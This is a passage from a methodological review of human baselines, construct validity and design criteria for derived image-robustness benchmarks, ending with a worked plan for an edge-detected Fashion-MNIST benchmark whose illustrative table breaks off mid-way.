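An error on a transformed image is evidence that a model is fragile only if the original label still fits. If a garment's edge map comes out blank, for example, a model's failure to recognise it is not evidence of fragility. Whether the label still fits is usually judged by what people see, so anyone making a derived benchmark needs a human baseline, a measure of how often people give the original label.

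Retraining a network on the transformed images can't show whether people still recognise them, because the network may find cues that people cannot see. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) covered photographs with small patches from other pictures. A network trained on such pictures classified 67.4% of new ones correctly, while the best of 19 people managed 35.7%. The pictures therefore still contain information about their labels, but a network that fails to use it does no worse than most people.

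### How the design of a study moves the baseline

In a forced-choice study, people pick a label from a fixed list and must answer even when unsure. A classifier has to do the same, so the scores are comparable, but they include lucky guesses. With k options, someone who recognises a share r of the images and guesses evenly on the rest scores

accuracy = r + (1 − r)/k.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such choices matter by asking 153 people questions about pictures from ten existing benchmarks. On 192 of the questions, people scored 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the original lists of options, where guessing gives about 25%. By the formula that corrects for guessing, they knew about 47% of the answers with two options and 44% with the original lists, so most of the drop comes from fewer lucky guesses.

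Viewing time also affects accuracy. People who saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards were right 66.9% of the time. Those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked were right 81.0% of the time, and on one benchmark the gap was 24 points. Thirteen of 20 models beat people with brief viewing, but only six beat people with unlimited viewing. Brief viewing is useful for studying how vision works, but unlimited viewing is a better test of whether a label is still recoverable.

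Display size made little difference on average (2.7 points), but it can matter for fine detail. On a benchmark of small objects in large pictures, people scored at most 60.6% without zooming in, compared with a published human score of 98.95%. Fashion-MNIST pictures are only 28 pixels wide, so the experimenter has to enlarge them for a modern screen, and software that smooths the enlarged picture changes the edge map people see.

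The right number of observers depends on the purpose. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) used 40 people with many trials each because it studied the biases of individual observers. Checking each image's label requires several people to see that image. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) kept a question only if at least three of four people solved it, while *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) required all three annotators to be right. If each person has a 90% chance of naming an image correctly, the image passes the first rule 95% of the time and the second 73%. If people guess between two options, it passes 31% and 12.5% of the time, but with ten options both figures are below 0.5%.

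People also need practice with the task, preferably on different material from the test. Li and colleagues used other distortions in their practice rounds so that nobody could learn the tested ones in advance. Participants in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025), a study of object outlines, practised on other object categories. But each participant then saw nine fragmented versions of every object before its complete outline, so familiarity may have helped them recognise the complete outlines. The researchers ran a control experiment with ten more people to check for learning.

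Average accuracy does not show whether observers fail on the same images. For this, researchers use error consistency,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Two people who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. Errors that cluster on certain edge maps suggest that those maps have lost their labels, whereas scattered errors are more likely to be slips.

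Few benchmark reports explain how they measured human performance. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports that introduced visual question-answering benchmarks. Fifty-two gave no human score, another 28 gave one without the number of participants, and only one stated a time limit.

### Why the makers' own inspection is weak evidence

People who make derived benchmarks often check the images by eye, as Mu and Gilmer did for MNIST-C. But they know the labels, and it is easy to see a coat in a few lines after being told what they show.

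Kelly and colleagues' results show how wrong such judgements can be. They wrote 315 questions, some with pictures, and accepted only those they judged easy for ordinary people. Four people who had not worked on each question then tried to answer it. They answered correctly 80.3% of the time, and 64 questions failed the requirement that at least three of the four people get them right. An audit removed another 115 for problems such as ambiguity and wrong reference answers. However, a reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to slips by the person answering, so a wrong answer does not always mean the question is bad.

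Measuring human performance also changes how to interpret a model's score. In *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether viewers can combine local cues into a whole, people recognised about 66% of the targets, while three models given the same questions scored no more than 30%. The best model was therefore about 36 points behind people, rather than the 70 points it would be if people were assumed to score 100%.

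### Attacked images that people misread

An attack within the perturbation budget is supposed to leave an image's correct label unchanged. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this for CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack and misclassified 2,629 attacked test images. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled these images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unattacked versions.

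On average, the participants recognised about 64% of the attacked images. If they could also recognise all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. Roughly 3 or 4 of the missing 9.5 points are not due to the attack, because the participants also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unattacked versions.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of its four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The others showed nothing clear. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

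A classifier that labelled these 10,000 attacked images exactly as people do could therefore score at most about 93%. The team also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data, and the fitted curves level off near 90%. They conclude that perfect robustness is impossible on this benchmark.

The human study supports the narrower conclusion that a robust accuracy above 93% is possible in principle, but would partly reflect a failure to detect changes that people can see. Robust accuracy is scored against the original label, so a network that still classified an image as "horse" after an attack had turned the horse into something else would be marked correct, even though people would disagree. The 93% figure is also specific to this network and attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary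 ones. The figure is a rough estimate because the study had only three human labellers, all from the research team.

The same problem could affect Ding and colleagues' comparison of Fashion-MNIST photographs with their edge maps. At the budget of 0.3, people might misidentify some of the attacked photographs, but anyone who can recognise an edge map should still recognise it after the attack. Part of the 21-point difference in robust accuracy could therefore come from photographs whose labels no longer fit. Showing the attacked photographs to people would reveal whether the labels still fit.

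Networks can also confidently classify images in which people see no object. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) altered random noise until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary along about 10. The photographs served as a stand-in for human perception. Across 18 networks, the images for those with higher robust accuracy varied along fewer dimensions, but even for the most robust network they varied along far more than the photographs did.

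### A contest in which people decide the label

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest with no perturbation budget. Attackers have full access to a model and may submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, including new photographs, computer renderings and composites. People have to label these pictures because they need not come from labelled originals.

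In the contest described by Brown and Olsson (2018) in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, an attack succeeds only if all the human labellers agree that the picture is obviously a bird, for example, and the model confidently answers "bicycle". The organisers throw out everything else, such as a bird riding a bicycle, which is ambiguous, or an aerial view of a park, which is not obviously either. The defending team can appeal against the labellers' decision. Models may decline to answer, but they must get at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures right, so a model cannot win by never answering.

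Under this rule, nobody can blame a successful attack on a doubtful label. However, a single hesitant labeller can disqualify a picture, so an undefeated model might still fail on pictures that most people recognise. Human labelling is also slow, and the organisers planned to limit each team to ten attacks a day.

### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

The comparisons from here on involve no attacker.

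ImageNet-C tested how well networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs handled unfamiliar images. Newer networks learn from huge collections of web pictures, such as LAION, which already contain blur, noise and compression damage. A good score may reflect familiarity with these distortions, so Li and colleagues designed six artificial ones that rarely occur on the web. They applied each at five strengths to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories.

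The 19 participants sat in a dark room at a fixed distance from the screen. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They completed 11,400 trials in total and earned a bonus for each block in which they scored above 90%. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. EVA, a large network pretrained on millions of images, had the highest overall score. The last column is for a different network, which scored 57.3% before it trained on the distortions.

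| Distortion | ResNet-50 | EVA | Average person | Best person | Network trained on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other pictures | 28.0 | 48.8 | 50.8 | 58.0 | 80.6 |
| Vertical line segments | 18.8 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 55.3 | 93.6 |
| Shifted strips and colours | 20.8 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 78.7 | 96.8 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 23.4 | 97.2 | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.8 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 21.2 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 | 89.8 |
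| Patches from other pictures | 7.0 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 | 67.4 |
| Average | 19.9 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 55.2 | 87.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers on unfamiliar distortions. Two general-purpose models of the time, GPT-4o (54.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%), also beat the average person. ResNet-50, the standard network in many older studies, did far worse than people on every distortion.

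EVA's lead comes mainly from the last three distortions. At the strongest level, the patches cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models get the answer from the remaining background rather than by recognising the damaged object. The models also make different mistakes from people, with an error consistency of at most about 0.45. The time limit may have held people back as well, especially on the mosaics, where it takes a while to ignore the small pictures and see the large one.

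### Outlines and sketches

Lonnqvist and colleagues' experiment is closer to an edge-map benchmark. They extracted the outlines of everyday objects and broke them into fragments. Fifty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 12 categories.

People and most of the models almost always recognised complete outlines, but people did better than most models on fragmented ones. With 35% of the fragments present, people were right about half the time, while the models were barely above the 8.3% expected from guessing. According to the researchers' fitted curves, with all the fragments present, people score about 80%, models whose final layer was refitted to fragmented images about 45%, and models without refitting about 15%. GPT-4o was an exception and came close to human performance. Models trained on more images generally did better.

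A high Canny threshold can break an outline into pieces that a person joins up without noticing, so the dataset's maker may see nothing wrong with an edge map that many models can no longer classify correctly. Errors on such maps reflect a weakness in the models, unlike errors on a blank map.

In *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on sketches drawn by people, but did not measure whether the models recognise the sketches. In one test, they gave nine models a sketch, the object's name and a shuffled list of its parts, and asked for the order in which the parts were drawn. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.79 for agreement with people on the order of pairs of parts. It also scored 0.79 with a blank canvas and 0.83 with no image, so it did not need the sketch.

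Another test used the models' internal attention to identify which area of an image they focused on when asked about a particular part of an object. In a pilot study, attention located the part less accurately in greyscale copies than in photographs, and accuracy fell further as sketches became sparser. When asked about parts the object did not have, the models still described a location. Tests of such models on edge maps should therefore include the same questions with a blank image, since the wording alone may reveal the answer.

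### Humanity's First Exam

The best models of late 2026 still make visual mistakes that most people would not. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 short questions, 58% of which include an image. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants that may, for instance, rename the objects or change the layout.

Each model answers every question six times. If it is right c times, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is

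C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Six right answers give 1, five give 1/3 and four give 1/15. Multiplying the values for the four questions gives the family's consistency score.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their consistency scores averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, with refusals accounting for 4.4 points of its drop. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, most often misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Another AI model classified the errors, and the share was 72% when a second one classified them.

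On the 136 original questions in the final test, individuals were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' accuracy on a single try. Nobody measured human consistency, but if people's errors were independent, only about 21% of runs of 16 answers would be perfect. The results therefore do not show that people are more reliable overall. Before the final selection, however, people did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical and verbal ones, while the models did worst on the visual ones.

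How questions are selected also affects how large the gap between people and models looks. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.8% on Humanity's First Exam with a single try, but 65.6% on HumanSightBench with three tries per question. Su and colleagues had kept only questions that all three annotators solved, then removed those that were too easy for models. The remaining tasks are ones that people do well and models do badly, so the results do not show how common such tasks are.

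The consistency score resembles robust accuracy in that one failure can outweigh many successes. Kelly and colleagues also kept only variants that at least one of seven earlier models had answered incorrectly. But they finalised the questions before testing most of the 18 models, whereas an attacker would keep changing the image until the model under test failed.

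## Which criteria should a derived robustness benchmark meet?

A derived benchmark can preserve the label of every image and still measure the wrong thing, for instance when a rounding step cancels every permitted attack. Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did, because they cannot observe a person's anxiety directly and check a questionnaire against it. To address the problem, they developed a theory of validity, which researchers have recently begun to apply to AI benchmarks.

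### Construct validity in psychology

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains construct validity, an idea that a committee of the American Psychological Association had recently introduced. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that psychologists suppose people have and that affects their test results. Construct validity matters when researchers accept no single outcome or fixed set of tasks as a full definition of the attribute.

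In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety is an interpretation of this correlation, and the test might measure academic ambition instead. If further studies find that scores also correlate with other students' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with loss of efficiency under electric shock (0.55), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, then anxiety is the better explanation.

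Cronbach and Meehl call the laws that connect a construct to observations and to other constructs its nomological network. Some of the laws for adversarial robustness are certain. True robust accuracy cannot rise with a larger perturbation budget, and it cannot exceed clean accuracy. Borji's score on attacked cats and dogs was higher than clean accuracy, so it could not be a robust accuracy. Other laws are only expectations, such as adversarially trained networks outscoring ordinary ones.

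Suppose ten networks were predicted to rank similarly on attacked edge maps and attacked photographs, but their rankings differ greatly. There are three possible explanations. The edge-map test may not measure resistance to attack, resistance may not be a single property that carries over from one kind of image to another, or one of the attacks may have been too weak. If an attack was too weak, the experimenter should repeat the study with a stronger one before reporting anything. An experimenter who instead revises the test or the theory needs new data to check the revision.

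Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same edge-map scores could be good evidence about training methods for black-and-white images and poor evidence about the security of a camera system. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, turn this into a procedure for machine learning. They write

M(F) ∧ A → I,

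where M(F) stands for the scores of a set of models F, A for further assumptions, and I for the conclusion. Researchers state I, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each one, and narrow I where the evidence is weak. Broader conclusions need more assumptions.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the procedure to ImageNet. When other researchers rebuilt its test set by the original method, models' accuracy fell by about 11% to 14%, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings better than claims about absolute accuracy. However, their evidence on rankings concerns accuracy on clean images. Rankings are less dependable under attack, since Dong and colleagues saw two defences swap ranks when only the attack's budget or number of steps changed.

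### Content, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity

A test has content validity if its items fairly sample everything it is supposed to cover, which for a corruption benchmark is the ways images degrade. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) criticises such benchmarks for grouping degradations by design rather than by how images form. Fog, for instance, lies in front of the lens, motion blur arises during the exposure, and compression damage comes afterwards. A suite with ten kinds of sensor noise and no fog would have poor content validity however many images it contained. The paper adds that equal nominal levels of degradation may affect models differently, so "severity 3" is not a common unit.

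Campbell and Fiske (1959) introduced the ideas of convergent and discriminant validity in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Convergent validity requires different methods of measuring the same attribute to agree. Discriminant validity requires a test not to agree too closely with tests of other attributes. Their classic example of failure is a test of social intelligence whose memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching part of a test of mental alertness. The results gave no sign that social intelligence was a separate attribute.

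A robustness score has convergent validity if, say, PGD and a gradient-free attack rank networks similarly. Discriminant validity can fail on binary edge maps. If the inputs are rounded before they reach the network and the perturbation budget is below 0.5, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, so the two scores correlate perfectly and the robustness score adds no information. This follows from arithmetic alone. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar case, in which a mathematical analysis showed that scores on tests of "empathy" depended on how a judge perceives people in general.

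It helps to split robust accuracy into two factors:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × share of correct answers that survive the attack.

A network with 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy keeps two-thirds of its correct answers under attack. One with 70% clean and 56% robust accuracy keeps four-fifths, so it resists the attack better despite its lower robust accuracy. The share kept can also be misleading, because a network that recognises only the easiest pictures may keep nearly all of its correct answers.

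Campbell and Fiske also warn that every score reflects the measurement method as well as the attribute being measured. In an early study of animals, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel, about as closely as repeated measurements of either one. Hunger measured with the wheel and hunger measured with an obstruction box correlated at only 0.48. The wheel scores probably reflected running more than hunger. Gradient attacks can have the same problem. A network that masks its gradients does well against all of them, so agreement between two gradient attacks is weak evidence of robustness.

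Predictive validity is how well a test's results predict something that matters outside the test. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, measured it for ImageNet-C with 21 networks. The accuracy a network lost on the artificial corruptions correlated strongly with the accuracy it lost on the rebuilt ImageNet test set (0.86), but less strongly with the accuracy it lost on artistic renditions of the same kinds of object (0.57). ImageNet-C's predictive validity therefore depends on which images it is used to make predictions about. The study did not include adversarial attacks, so neither figure applies to them.

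### Reliability and difficulty

Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between very similar methods, and validity as agreement between very different ones. Repeating white-box PGD on Borji's Fashion-MNIST defence with new random starting points would probably give nearly the same accuracy each time, so the measurement would be reliable. But a black-box attack lowered accuracy further, so the white-box score was not a valid estimate of robust accuracy.

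More test images make a benchmark's results more reliable, but do not make it a better measure of robustness. At 80% accuracy, the standard error falls from about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 images to 0.4 with 10,000.

A benchmark can be difficult without measuring anything. For example, if every image is the same black square and ten labels are equally common, networks can only guess. An easy test can be a valid check for gross faults, but it cannot rank networks if nearly all of them pass.

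### What reviews of AI benchmarks found

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. That count is generous because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design better captured what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32.4% compared models with a human baseline. These percentages are approximate, since second reviewers checked 46 of the articles and agreed only moderately with the first reviewers.

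*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found similar gaps: 81% test only risks that were already known, 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests passed or failed, and only 34% state which risks they leave out.

While these reviews examined what benchmark makers wrote, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined scores in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests. Few if any of the benchmarks had been validated, so there was no trusted standard to compare them with. The researchers instead compared each benchmark with all the others by measuring how closely their rankings of the models correlated.

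They also analysed individual answers with a standard formula from educational testing,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. If separate abilities predict held-out answers much better, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

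Eight benchmarks were removed before the analysis, four because the best model scored barely higher than the median one, and four because scores depended on how models formatted their answers. One of the latter four told models to reply with a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong. A model that follows the instruction can't get those questions right, just as it can't recognise a trouser in the blank edge map labelled "trouser".

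Among the remaining 48, benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed weakly, and some pairs ranked models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders. Capability benchmarks agreed much better, but reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with one another. Sharing a scoring format (multiple choice, exact match, or marking by another AI model) predicted the similarity of two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did.

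One widely reported measure of social bias, BBQ-accuracy, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The right answer to many of its questions is "not answerable", and a model can miss that through poor reasoning without being biased. Other benchmarks did correlate as their makers would expect. Those that test whether models refuse harmful requests and those that test whether models wrongly refuse harmless ones ranked models in roughly opposite orders.

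Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement does not prove a benchmark is bad, because a concept like bias may have several parts that need not correlate. They also did not control for general ability, which could make tests of different skills look similar.

### Which findings apply to image tests

The reviewers looked at language models, so their percentages do not apply to image benchmarks, but several of the underlying problems do. Sampling error affects image scores in the same way, as does a lack of difference between the best and the median model.

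Bean and colleagues' advice on reused data fits derived benchmarks especially well. They ask makers to say what they reused, report the strengths and limitations of the original, compare scores on the old and new versions, and explain how the changes improve validity. Keeping the same garments and labels lets an experimenter trace a change in scores to the transformation, so their preference for new data over reused data is less convincing here. However, the derived benchmark inherits any wrong labels in its source.

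*Beyond Accuracy* found that resistance to attack and robustness to corruptions were almost uncorrelated, much as safety benchmarks agree only weakly with each other. Researchers therefore need evidence to treat "robustness" as one attribute. Comparisons should also account for clean accuracy, because general ability matters for images too.

Answer format directly affects only the scores of vision-language models, because ordinary classifiers just output a label. Classifier scores can similarly change with the attack's norm, its use of gradients and the point where it enters the system, even when the network stays the same.

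High robust accuracy on images is poor evidence that a network's vision resembles human vision. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench and found that a network can meet the robustness criterion while drawing category boundaries quite differently from people. The study covers only networks built for ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255.

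### Three published sets of criteria

Mu and Gilmer chose the MNIST-C corruptions by four principles. Each corruption should lower the accuracy of various models (non-triviality), leave people seeing the same digit (semantic invariance), and be one that could plausibly occur in use (realism). The set as a whole should cover many kinds of change without redundancy (breadth). Edge maps are the least realistic of the corruptions. Mu and Gilmer list them under "physical modification", next to spatter and stray lines, but few physical processes would turn a written digit into its outline.

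The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which Hendrycks and Woodside drafted in 2022, is about getting researchers to adopt a benchmark. It recommends a benchmark on which current models score low, with as few headline numbers as possible, a clear floor and ceiling, and enough test examples to detect a 1% improvement, usually at least a few thousand. A few thousand is reasonable if the tester compares networks image by image. Suppose two networks differ by one percentage point in accuracy, and exactly one of them is right on 6% of the images. That difference is about 2.2 standard errors with 3,000 images, just enough to detect, but only about 1.3 with 1,000.

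*What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford policy brief, assesses 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria. Most of the criteria concern whether other people can run, understand and maintain the benchmark. Benchmarks score 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion. On average, they scored highest on design (10.6 for foundation model benchmarks and 11.1 for the rest) and lowest on implementation (5.5 and 7.4). Seventeen had no easy-to-run scripts for reproducing the original results. That would be a serious fault in an edge-detected dataset, because different software can produce different images from the same thresholds. But the brief treats poor construct validity as an open problem, so a benchmark could score well and still fail to measure what it is meant to.

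### Where the criteria conflict

Makers of a derived benchmark should aim for a large gap between people and networks rather than a low network score, because it is easy to lower scores by removing the information needed to recognise the images. Suppose people recognise 95% of a set of edge maps and the best network recognises 80%. If raising the edge-detection thresholds lowers these figures to 65% and 55%, the new version looks harder, but the room for improvement has shrunk from 15 points to 10.

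The advice to report one number conflicts with Bean and colleagues' advice to measure the parts of a concept separately. On MNIST-C, two networks had similar averages, but one misread most of the brightened digits and the other misread most of the striped ones. Yu and colleagues, writing about harmful requests, suggest weighting each failure rate by how often the situation occurs, which also works for ordinary corruptions. Suppose 1% of a camera's pictures are foggy and 20% are dark, and a network fails on 60% of the foggy pictures and 10% of the dark ones. Fog then causes 0.6 errors per 100 pictures and poor light causes 2, even though fog contributes more to a plain average of the two failure rates.

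Such weights make no sense for an attacker, who will choose whichever attack works. The natural main metric for attacks is robust accuracy, published with the results for each attack.

The Center also wants benchmarks to stay comparable over time and advises against frequent updates, but robust accuracy scores need updating whenever someone finds a better attack. Benchmark makers can meet both needs by fixing the images and the perturbation budget, allowing stronger attacks to be added, and retesting older models against them. Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks on RobustBench partly to keep new defences from adapting too closely to AutoAttack.

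Realistic image changes are harder to control experimentally. Real bad weather changes brightness, contrast and detail together, so a fall in accuracy has several possible causes. Applying an edge detector is less realistic, but the results are easier to interpret. Whether realism or control matters more depends on the conclusion the benchmark's maker wants to draw. Realistic changes are needed to forecast performance in use, but not to study what makes robust training difficult.

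### How many different things does the benchmark test?

The Center for AI Safety warns that data with a simple generating process have few real dimensions, however many examples there are. Choosing one coefficient at random adds a single dimension. Running a Canny edge detector over Fashion-MNIST produces 70,000 new images, but the only new variety comes from one procedure with a few settings. The variety among the garments comes from the source dataset, and edge detection removes some of it.

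Laugros and colleagues show how to estimate the number of dimensions. They first measure how far training on one corruption helps with another. For corruptions A and B,

overlap = ½ × (gain on B from training on A / gain on B from training on B + gain on A from training on B / gain on A from training on A),

with negative results set to zero. If training on A brings 10 of the 40 points that training on B would bring on B, the first ratio is 0.25. If the second is 0.75, the overlap is 0.5.

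One study sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by their patterns of overlap, then checked the categories on 21 networks. The networks' losses on two corruptions correlated at 0.67 on average when both came from the same category, and at 0.10 when they came from different ones. The 40 corruptions therefore behaved more like six distinct ones, although one category was a mixed group that might have split further with more candidate corruptions.

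Benchmarks that drew their corruptions from more categories also better predicted losses on naturally altered images. The researchers built many small benchmarks and correlated their scores with losses on five sets of such images. With six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.668 when they came from two categories and 0.716 when they came from six. Using 18 corruptions, still spread evenly across categories, raised it only to 0.748.

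The fine-tuning results for MNIST-C allow a rough, one-way version of this calculation. Training on the other 30 corruptions improved performance on edge maps about a fifth as much as training on edge maps did. For shifted digits, the share was nearly three-quarters. Edge maps therefore seem to test something that most of the other corruptions do not. Including one edge detector probably extends what a suite tests, but five more with slightly different thresholds would probably add very little.

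### Six criteria and their signs of failure

The table lists criteria for a derived robustness benchmark, based on these ideas. A benchmark that fails one criterion may still support a narrower conclusion.

| Criterion | Observation that would show failure |
|---|---|
| Labels survive | People who have not seen the labels often misname transformed pictures whose originals they recognise |
| The threat model fits the new images | A simple step such as rounding undoes every permitted change, or a permitted change turns one class into another in people's eyes |
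| Lost accuracy can be attributed | A control that lacks the supposed cause changes the score just as much |
| Rankings hold across reasonable settings | Networks change places, by more than sampling error, after a small change in thresholds, severity or budget |
| Training on the transformation does not trivially solve the test | Brief training on it brings scores close to the ceiling, with no benefit on other changes |
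| Scores predict resistance to other attacks | Among networks with similar clean accuracy, those with higher scores resist new attacks no better |

The check on labels has to cover each class separately. With ten equally sized classes, the average could still be 95% even if half the images in one class had become unrecognisable.

Testers should use a rounding step to check whether the threat model is too weak, and human viewers to check whether it is too strong.

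Attributing a result to one cause requires a control for each rival explanation. Retraining the model on the transformed pictures tests whether unfamiliarity with them explains the result, and rounding each pixel of the original photographs to black or white tests whether two-valued pixels do. As with anxiety and ambition in Cronbach and Meehl's example, the evidence must count against the alternative as well as fit the preferred explanation.

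"Reasonable settings" could mean all settings at which people recognise the pictures about equally well. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that one model's advantage over another may disappear when a distribution shift becomes slightly stronger. Such a change can be a real finding about the models, but it means that results from one setting can't support a general claim.

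The criterion about training applies to benchmarks that test networks on unfamiliar images. When the training set is transformed too, as in the experiments of Ding and colleagues, networks are meant to train on the transformation. The question is then whether training against the benchmark's own attack also helps against other attacks. Cronbach and Meehl make the same distinction about coaching for intelligence tests. A test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching for it also improves schoolwork, but is a poor one if coaching improves only test-taking.

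For the last criterion, the new attacks must differ substantially from the benchmark's own. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021), an earlier paper by Laugros and colleagues, repeats a general recommendation to test with attacks whose results are not too correlated. An attack that uses a different norm or no gradients is more informative than PGD with a new step size. The comparison also needs enough networks. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 with ten networks or about 0.28 with 50. Closely related networks provide less independent evidence, so Desai and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole families of models.

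## How would one build and check an edge-detected benchmark?

Suppose a researcher makes an edge version of Fashion-MNIST to support two claims. The first is that, after adversarial training, networks given only a garment's edges keep a larger share of their correct answers under attack than networks given the photograph. The second is that scores on the edge maps show which training methods resist attack best. The first claim is about networks that people can train in practice, since no classifier of edge maps can beat the best possible robust classifier of photographs.

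The results given here for this benchmark are invented and purely illustrative. Figures credited to a named work are real.

### Decisions to make before testing

The researcher sets aside 10,000 of the 60,000 training photographs and uses only these to choose the detector settings. One way is to run the scikit-image Canny detector with σ = 1 and several pairs of thresholds, show the edge maps to people who have not seen the labels, and keep the pair whose maps let them name the most garments correctly.

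The researcher must choose the detector settings without using the test photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) uses the term "adaptivity gap" for the error that arises when a classifier has been adapted to its test images, and choosing detector settings on those images can cause the same problem. If a classifier's true accuracy were 50% under each of ten settings, and the researcher scored each setting on a different 1,000 images, the best score would on average be about 2.4 percentage points too high. With the same images for every setting, the scores would rise and fall together and the overestimate would be smaller.

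The attacker alters the photograph before the detector runs, so ε means the same thing for both kinds of network. If the attacker altered the edge map instead, rounding would undo any change below 0.5. The attacker knows the network and the detector, and the tester adapts the attack to each detector.

The budget should be too small to turn one garment into another. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reports how close images from different classes are. Among 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, the closest pair from different classes differed by at most 0.36 at any pixel, compared with 0.88 for MNIST and 0.07 for a set of traffic signs. An attacker with ε = 0.18 could change both images in that Fashion-MNIST pair into the image halfway between them, and any classifier would then misclassify at least one. A budget of 25/255,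 or about 0.10, is well below this limit. The 0.3 that Ding and colleagues used for Fashion-MNIST is above it, though perhaps only a few pairs are that close.

To build comparison models, the researcher trains a network of the same design five times with each of six methods, including ordinary and adversarial training. Each photograph network starts from the same weights as a matching edge network, so the starting weights cannot favour either image type. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) matched their networks this way in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, using 20 networks of each design per dataset. They had to enlarge the MNIST digits and give them three colour channels to match CIFAR-10, but edge maps already have the same format as their photographs.

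### The control runs

The table gives illustrative accuracies in percent on the 10,000 test garments, with an attack budget of 25/255.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 92 | 1 | 86 | 70 |
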